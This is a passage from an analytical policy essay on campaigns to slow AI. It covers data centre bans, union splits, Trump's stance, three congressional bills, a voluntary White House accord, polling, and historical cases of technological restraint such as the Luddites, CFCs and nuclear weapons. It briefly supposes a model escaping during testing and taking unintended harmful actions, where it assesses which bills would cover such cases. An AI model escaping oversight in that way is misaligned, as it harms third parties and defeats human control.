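Local bans on data centres also do more for towns worried about noise and water than for people who want to slow AI. If a project goes elsewhere, the town has still solved its problem, but the project has only been delayed. By a rough estimate, a 50-megawatt data centre could run about 35,000 H100 chips, enough to train some frontier models, but a company can train a model in any state with enough power. Local bans would slow AI noticeably only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites.

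### Unions and President Trump

The campaign has split the labour movement. Ginny Hogan writes in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides. Construction unions want the work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), North America's Building Trades Unions has been among the loudest supporters of data centres, while other unions in the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, fear that AI will take their members' jobs. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, describes construction unions joining the technology companies against local opponents. City Journal's *The Labor Movement’s AI Split* (2026) puts the professional and public-sector unions on the other side.

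Both groups are acting reasonably in their own interests. An electrician gets paid for building a data centre, however the models run there later affect office workers. Hogan thinks the building unions could still ally with opponents, because public hostility puts the unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. New York's order is a step towards this, since its guidance for communities covers union agreements, local hiring and apprenticeships. But those terms benefit construction workers and would not help a clerk whose job AI replaces.

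President Trump has defended data centres, calling New York's moratorium a "terrible decision" (King, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*, 2026). He said it would drive jobs and tax revenue to other states (Reuters, *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium*, 2026). On 31 August he urged communities to "let Data Reign" and said that only those that wanted to end up "backwards and poor" should refuse (ABC7 New York, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026).

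Trump's prediction that companies will leave New York for other states is reasonable if New York acts alone, but it becomes less convincing as other states add restrictions. Texas, an obvious destination for those companies, paused its own grid connections within weeks.

### Three proposals in Congress and a voluntary accord

Campaigners for AI laws won their clearest victory in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That left California free to pass SB 53 later that year, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they are weaker than some campaigners wanted. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to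 bring it closer to California's law.

Members of Congress have since made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how early the government would get involved.

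| Proposal | Main control point | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sale or deployment, if officials find a model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Sale or deployment, for every advanced model | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Building | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

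Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find a reason to stop a model, whereas the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for permission. The main provisions of both acts would do little about a model that escapes during testing or that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act could do more in these cases because evaluators would already be inside the company. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its limits on the growth of capabilities come closest to a capability ban, though they would slow development rather than prohibit a particular kind of system.

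The SAFE AI Act would also be the slowest to take effect, since most of its measures would not start for 18 months. It is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as having a Republican backer. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December, and any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

Meanwhile the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after the administration's new term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

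The accord applies earlier in a model's life than the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would, because auditors could examine how a company builds and tests its models. It will also start much sooner than any law. But companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the government gains no power to block a model if the auditors find something alarming. A company could withdraw, or sign and do the minimum, as many Nottingham hosiers did with the price agreements of 1811.

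### Polls and the 2026 elections

American opinion has turned against data centres quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, in which 44 per cent supported building them and 42 per cent were opposed. By August 2026, opposition in Heatmap's polling had reached 75 per cent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July. The gap between the two summer results is probably due more to differences in wording and method than to a sudden change in opinion between July and August.

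Opposition to data centres does not measure support for restricting AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates, a concern that someone who uses ChatGPT every day might share.

Polls about AI itself show support for caution too, though the results depend on the question. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute was campaigning for that position, and the figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept a safe system. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 per cent supported a pause on some large-scale AI development, while YouGov's differently worded questions produced figures closer to 60 per cent. Few respondents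 would have had any reason to think about the drawbacks a pause might have.

Strong opinions on AI also decide few votes. A Siena University poll in August found that New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one, and Hochul put it at the centre of her re-election campaign. Yet in an October poll by Quinnipiac University, only 2 per cent of likely voters called AI data centres the most important issue in the race for governor, while 22 per cent named the economy and 19 per cent the cost of living. Some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills, so the 2 per cent figure probably understates the moratorium's appeal, but a politician could not expect to win on the moratorium alone.

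Opposition to data centres nonetheless "transformed the midterm election landscape", Levy wrote in August 2026, before the election, in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. After the election, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and would probably have gained many of their new seats without the issue.

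Transformer also reported that candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those backed by pro-safety groups did well. This is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because both groups choose their candidates and a Democratic wave helps whoever backed Democrats. The results may still affect how legislators behave, since the industry had spent tens of millions of dollars partly to show that regulating it was politically dangerous. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely in the new Congress, but a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

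## Which conditions favour lasting restraint, and does AI meet them?

Campaigners who win a restriction on AI will have to make it last. Some restrictions on earlier technologies collapsed within months, while others have held for decades. Seven conditions might explain the difference. The table compares ten cases, starting with the most lasting.

"Substitute" means people had another way to do the job. "Visible harm" means the public could see damage before the restriction began, and "early" means the technology was not yet in wide use. "No rival" means nobody outside the restriction could easily take over the work.

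| Case | Result | Substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Allies in government | Early | Enforceable | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Production almost ended worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's hours in textile mills | Limits lasted and became stricter | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after 1833 | Partly |
| Nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk | No test since 1989 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
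| Chemical weapons | Rare, but some governments still used them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| German nuclear power | Last reactor closed in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Abroad | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GM crops in Europe | Approvals stopped for about five years, few crops since | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshing machines after 1830 | Rare for about ten years | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | By arson | Yes |
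| SCoPEx balloon | Harvard gave up, companies began their own work | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shearing frames in Yorkshire | Small shops stopped, large mills did not | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Nottingham price agreements | Many hosiers ignored them within months | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

These entries are judgements, and someone else might fill in a few of them differently. Even so, two columns stand out. The six most lasting restrictions all had allies in government and limits that somebody could at least partly enforce. The other four had no allies in government and no enforcement other than arson. This pattern is partly circular, because a legal restriction needs politicians to pass it and officials to apply it.

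### Testing each condition

A substitute seems to help restraint last mainly when producers can make money from it. CFC makers had a more profitable substitute to sell. Most of the machines that workers broke had a substitute too, because people had always done the job by hand. But when Yorkshire's small masters went back to hand shears in 1812, the large mills undercut them.

A government can find and negotiate with a few producers, as Germany did with its four nuclear utilities. Scattered owners are hard to regulate, but rioters can still stop them from using a machine because they are also hard to protect. Threshing machines belonged to thousands of farmers, and rioters kept them out of use for about ten years.

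Visible harm helped the campaigns against CFCs and nuclear power. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks at geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It notes that opponents still cite events from decades ago, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events create opposition or just give existing opponents a memorable example. European campaigners stopped GM crops without any such event, and Parliament refused the handloom weavers a minimum wage even though everyone could see how poor they were.

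Allies in Parliament got the Factory Acts passed, and the German Greens became a governing party. The American nuclear freeze campaign had many allies in Congress, but not enough to win. The Swing rioters had almost no political allies but did better than the freeze campaign, at least for a decade, because they relied on farmers' fear of fire.

Early timing made the SCoPEx balloon easy to stop. Early opposition can also make later restraint easier, because producers learn to cut costs by building a technology, and slowing construction keeps it expensive. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady proportion until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed both building and learning. Restraint doesn't have to come early, though, since governments restricted CFCs after they had been on sale for half a century. Early restraint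 can also depend on very few people. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the editor of a major journal broke with this. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

The Factory Acts worked much better once inspectors could catch employers breaking them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no inspectors, but European armies still did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, mainly because they feared retaliation. Even good enforcement can fail when the work can move beyond the law's reach. Magistrates could punish a Spitalfields master who underpaid his weavers, but not one who sent the work to Macclesfield.

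The Montreal Protocol dealt with rivals by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Germany's nuclear exit has lasted without a similar measure, and French reactors do not undermine it, because German campaigners mainly wanted reactors out of Germany. Rivals therefore matter more when the aim, such as protecting the ozone layer, requires other countries to stop too. Among the ten cases, only CFCs and chemical weapons involved a worldwide ban, and both bans could survive a few violations.

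### How restraint can backfire

The most obvious way a campaign can backfire is by provoking repression. Courts sentenced Luddites and Swing rioters to hanging or transportation, including some who had asked only for better wages. But repression does not always defeat a campaign's aim, since the threshing machines did not return after the trials of 1830–31.

Displacement means that the work moves elsewhere, as when Heathcoat took his lace-making from Loughborough to Devon. Whether this counts as a backfire depends on what people objected to. The Loughborough lace workers lost their jobs, but a town that objects to a data centre's noise may be content to see it built elsewhere.

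When people evade a rule, it stays in place but the activity continues. Mill owners staggered their workers' hours, and police in cities that had banned facial recognition asked other forces to run their searches. Campaigners may be no worse off than before, but evasion can make the activity harder to see. The private camera network in New Orleans was less open to public control than a police system would have been.

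A restriction can also bind only the weaker or more compliant producers, as it did in Yorkshire and Nottingham. It then benefits the employers the campaigners most wanted to change. This is a danger for AI too, because many current limits are voluntary, and a company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not.

Sometimes, however, an uneven restriction creates an ally, as the prospect of rules that bound only American producers did with DuPont.

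### Do violent tactics cost a movement support?

A campaign can also lose public support by using violence. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had people read about a clash between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists were violent, readers supported them less and the white nationalists more.

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) used six experiments to test tactics such as blocking roads and vandalism across several causes. In all six, extreme tactics reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. People found the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) found a similar effect outside experiments, using a survey that was under way in Spain when a protest in Barcelona turned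 into a riot. Support for the protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points.

A radical group may nevertheless help a moderate one. In two further experiments with 2,772 people, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates probably looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not raise support.

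Most of this evidence records what people said straight after reading a short description, not whether a law or an employer's behaviour changed. The experiments are more relevant to people who want Congress to pass a law, and so need public support, than to the Nottingham knitters, who won their price rises by frightening hosiers. Attacking a building would do little to stop an AI model, because its developer can run copies elsewhere.

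### Forgotten technologies and famous successes

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because unbuilt technologies leave little trace. Few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, or of OGAS, an early version of the internet that a Soviet committee rejected. When people learn of such projects, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which need further study.

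Some of the historical examples look doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. In a stranger case, hardly anyone in England built mechanised sawmills for centuries, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The best evidence on Maas's list concerns nuclear weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This count is more informative than a set of striking stories because it includes the programmes that succeeded. It still overstates restraint somewhat, because some governments only considered a bomb and others could rely on American protection.

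Famous successes create the opposite bias. Historians have written much more about the campaign against CFCs, because it worked, than about petitions that ministers ignored. Studying only successful campaigns may show that they all had angry supporters and sympathetic politicians, but not how many failed campaigns had them too. For example, Joanna Redden and colleagues counted 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Without knowing how many similar systems survived protests, we can't tell how often protest succeeds.

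The two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, especially when one condition leads to another. For example, restraint gained allies in government because the ozone hole was a visible harm, and those allies then agreed on enforceable limits. We can use the comparison to disprove claims that restraint always fails or always needs a disaster, but not to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

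### How much did protest add?

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests, tried to estimate how much protests had increased the chance of various kinds of restraint. Harrison counted open letters and lobbying by campaign groups as protest.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of what protest added, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
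| End of the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
| Halt to GM approvals in Europe | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| German nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| American CFC bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison originally measured the effect of protest as 100 per cent minus the chance that restraint would have happened without it. A reader pointed out in the comments that this wrongly treats restraint as certain once people protested, just because it happened. The right comparison is between the chance of restraint with protest and the chance without it.

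Suppose restraint had a 60 per cent chance with protest and a 30 per cent chance without it, so that protest added 30 percentage points. The original formula would have subtracted the 30 from 100 instead of from 60, giving protest a contribution of 70 points. Harrison accepted this criticism and changed the definition.

The corrected method still needs two probabilities that nobody can observe, and Harrison spent only a few hours on each case. The estimate for the American CFC bans looks low, because campaigners organised the boycott and petitioned a regulator. However, the scientific findings might have led to a ban anyway.

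The ranking is more useful than the numbers. After the British targets, which did not stop any particular technology, the highest estimates are for an experiment that had not begun and crops that few Europeans grew. Estimates are lower where companies had built expensive plants or where several governments had to agree. This pattern fits the evidence that early campaigns face weaker opposition but does not independently support it, because Harrison drew on many of the same cases.

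### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of having few producers. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and they all need advanced chips from a few factories. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. This concentration is largely why Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor AI chips. The treaty they propose would ban research into making chips that nobody could track. The advantage may shrink because the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

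Some of the producers also want limits. Holmes reported in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft echoed Anthropic's call for a slowdown in September 2026, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg subtly disagreed. On 30 November, Sam Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He would let these limits rise as confidence in safety grew, and thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

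Like DuPont, the companies are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. But DuPont could replace CFCs with something more profitable. An AI company could keep selling today's models or develop specialised ones, but neither is likely to earn as much as a system that could do most kinds of work.

Profit makes restraint harder for AI than for some other technologies people have resisted. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount. But those benefits would be spread across the world, and no company could charge everyone for a cooler climate, whereas AI companies can charge their customers directly. The restraint on geoengineering is therefore weak evidence that people would give up something as profitable as AI.

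Military value makes restraint harder still. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that chemical weapons offer few advantages and many drawbacks, while AI offers enormous economic and military advantages. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

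Nuclear arms control began with a failure but later produced a treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. By that reasoning, neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a halt that leaves the other permanently ahead.

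Restraint is also harder to sustain when a technology is widely useful and spreads quickly. Suleyman argues that technologies with many uses are harder to contain than those with a single purpose, and that falling prices add to the difficulty. Transistors became cheap, while fighter jets never did. A trained model is even easier to copy than a transistor. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on cryptography as a precedent for restricting research. Until 1996 the government classed encryption as a munition, which held back private development. The controls lasted for decades, but officials loosened them as companies came to need encryption for ordinary business. AI already has far more commercial uses.

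Campaigners are late for AI in general but may be early for superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering could work in a field where so many people have built careers. Maas lists other features that helped past restraint, including a long wait for any profitable product and control by a single institution, and finds them weak or absent in AI. In 2022 Maas said the same of public aversion, but that has changed, at least in the United States, where most people now oppose data centres.

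Most of the harm from AI so far is small compared with what campaigners fear. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how people learn about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Holding back today has value if people might learn tomorrow that they should stop. The paper nonetheless calls the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. That is a reasonable judgement about 2023, but it is weak evidence about the next few years, because we would expect to see a series of harmless steps whether or not a dangerous one follows.

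The greatest difficulty is that restraint might have to be complete. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks that two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so closing one of them helps. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even restrictions as strong as those on nuclear power would not be enough. This applies only to systems that dangerous, and partial restraint still helps with job losses, surveillance or fraud.

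### Three readings of the history

In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the Luddites were fighting over the terms on which employers used machines, and compares them with workers who face large technology companies today. His account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the croppers and power-loom breakers, though the croppers had tried legal means before they broke anything. If Merchant is right, the Luddites are a better precedent for bargaining over AI at work than for banning it, but this does not show whether a ban is possible.

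In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that useful technologies spread by default. They expect a "Luddite reaction" of bans, boycotts and moratoriums but think it unlikely to succeed, because countries and companies will not give up such valuable technologies on their own. They add that societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse. Past attempts to keep out general-purpose technologies support part of this argument. The Ottoman Empire, for instance, resisted the printing press until 1727 but then adopted it.

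Suleyman is less fatalistic than this summary suggests. He ends the book's opening chapter by insisting that "containment must be possible", by which he means a mix of technical, social and legal controls. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he named the strict licensing of aircraft as a success and wanted to ban AI from election campaigns. Licensing made flying very safe but did not stop aircraft from spreading around the world, so it is a precedent for strict rules rather than for a halt.

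Maas and Harrison think restraint is possible, though not easy. They disagree with Suleyman partly about what counts as success. Maas cites Japan's rulers, who restricted firearms for about 250 years. That would count as a failure if success means preventing a technology from ever spreading, but a much shorter delay would satisfy someone who wants ten more years for safety research.

Harrison also objects to comparing AI with electricity or the printing press. Individual inventors developed those technologies, often with modest equipment, whereas a few companies with enormous data centres train frontier AI models. A government has a better chance of restraining a few companies than many individual inventors. This is a good objection when applied to training, but once somebody releases a model, it spreads like other software, and Suleyman's account becomes more convincing.

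### Is a movement about jobs a guide to one about catastrophe?

The Luddites wanted to protect their wages and trades, while many people who want to stop advanced AI fear that it could kill everyone. A temporary delay serves these aims differently. A labourer who kept threshing work for ten more winters benefited even though the machines came back. Delaying a catastrophe by ten years is also valuable, but it solves the problem only if people use the time to make AI safe.

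Money can settle many disputes about work, as it did for the Pacific dockworkers and the musicians. Because no payment could make up for human extinction, people campaigning to prevent it have less room to compromise on the outcome, though they can still compromise on timing or methods.

Workers can also show what they are losing. The knitters could point to their wages and the handloom weavers to their empty looms, but people who warn of catastrophe have to rely on forecasts. Anyone who doubts the forecasts has no reason to accept the sacrifice. Most of these campaigners also can't stop production by striking. The main exception is AI researchers, who are hard to replace for now.

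In one respect, catastrophe should be easier to negotiate about than the loss of a trade. A mill owner could grow rich while the croppers lost their work, but nobody who builds a lethal superintelligence would escape its effects. Rivals who believed this would have a common interest in stopping, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had in avoiding nuclear war. But company leaders and governments disagree about how likely the danger is, and each may think it can build the system more safely than its competitors.

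The Luddites are therefore a fair guide to disputes about jobs and pay, and to how competition breaks voluntary agreements. CFCs and nuclear weapons are closer, though imperfect, comparisons for a worldwide halt. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The nuclear comparison also offers one reason for hope, because it shows that political limits can shift quickly after a shock. For a few years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments seriously discussed handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1940. But campaigners who fear an irreversible catastrophe cannot safely wait for one to change people's minds.
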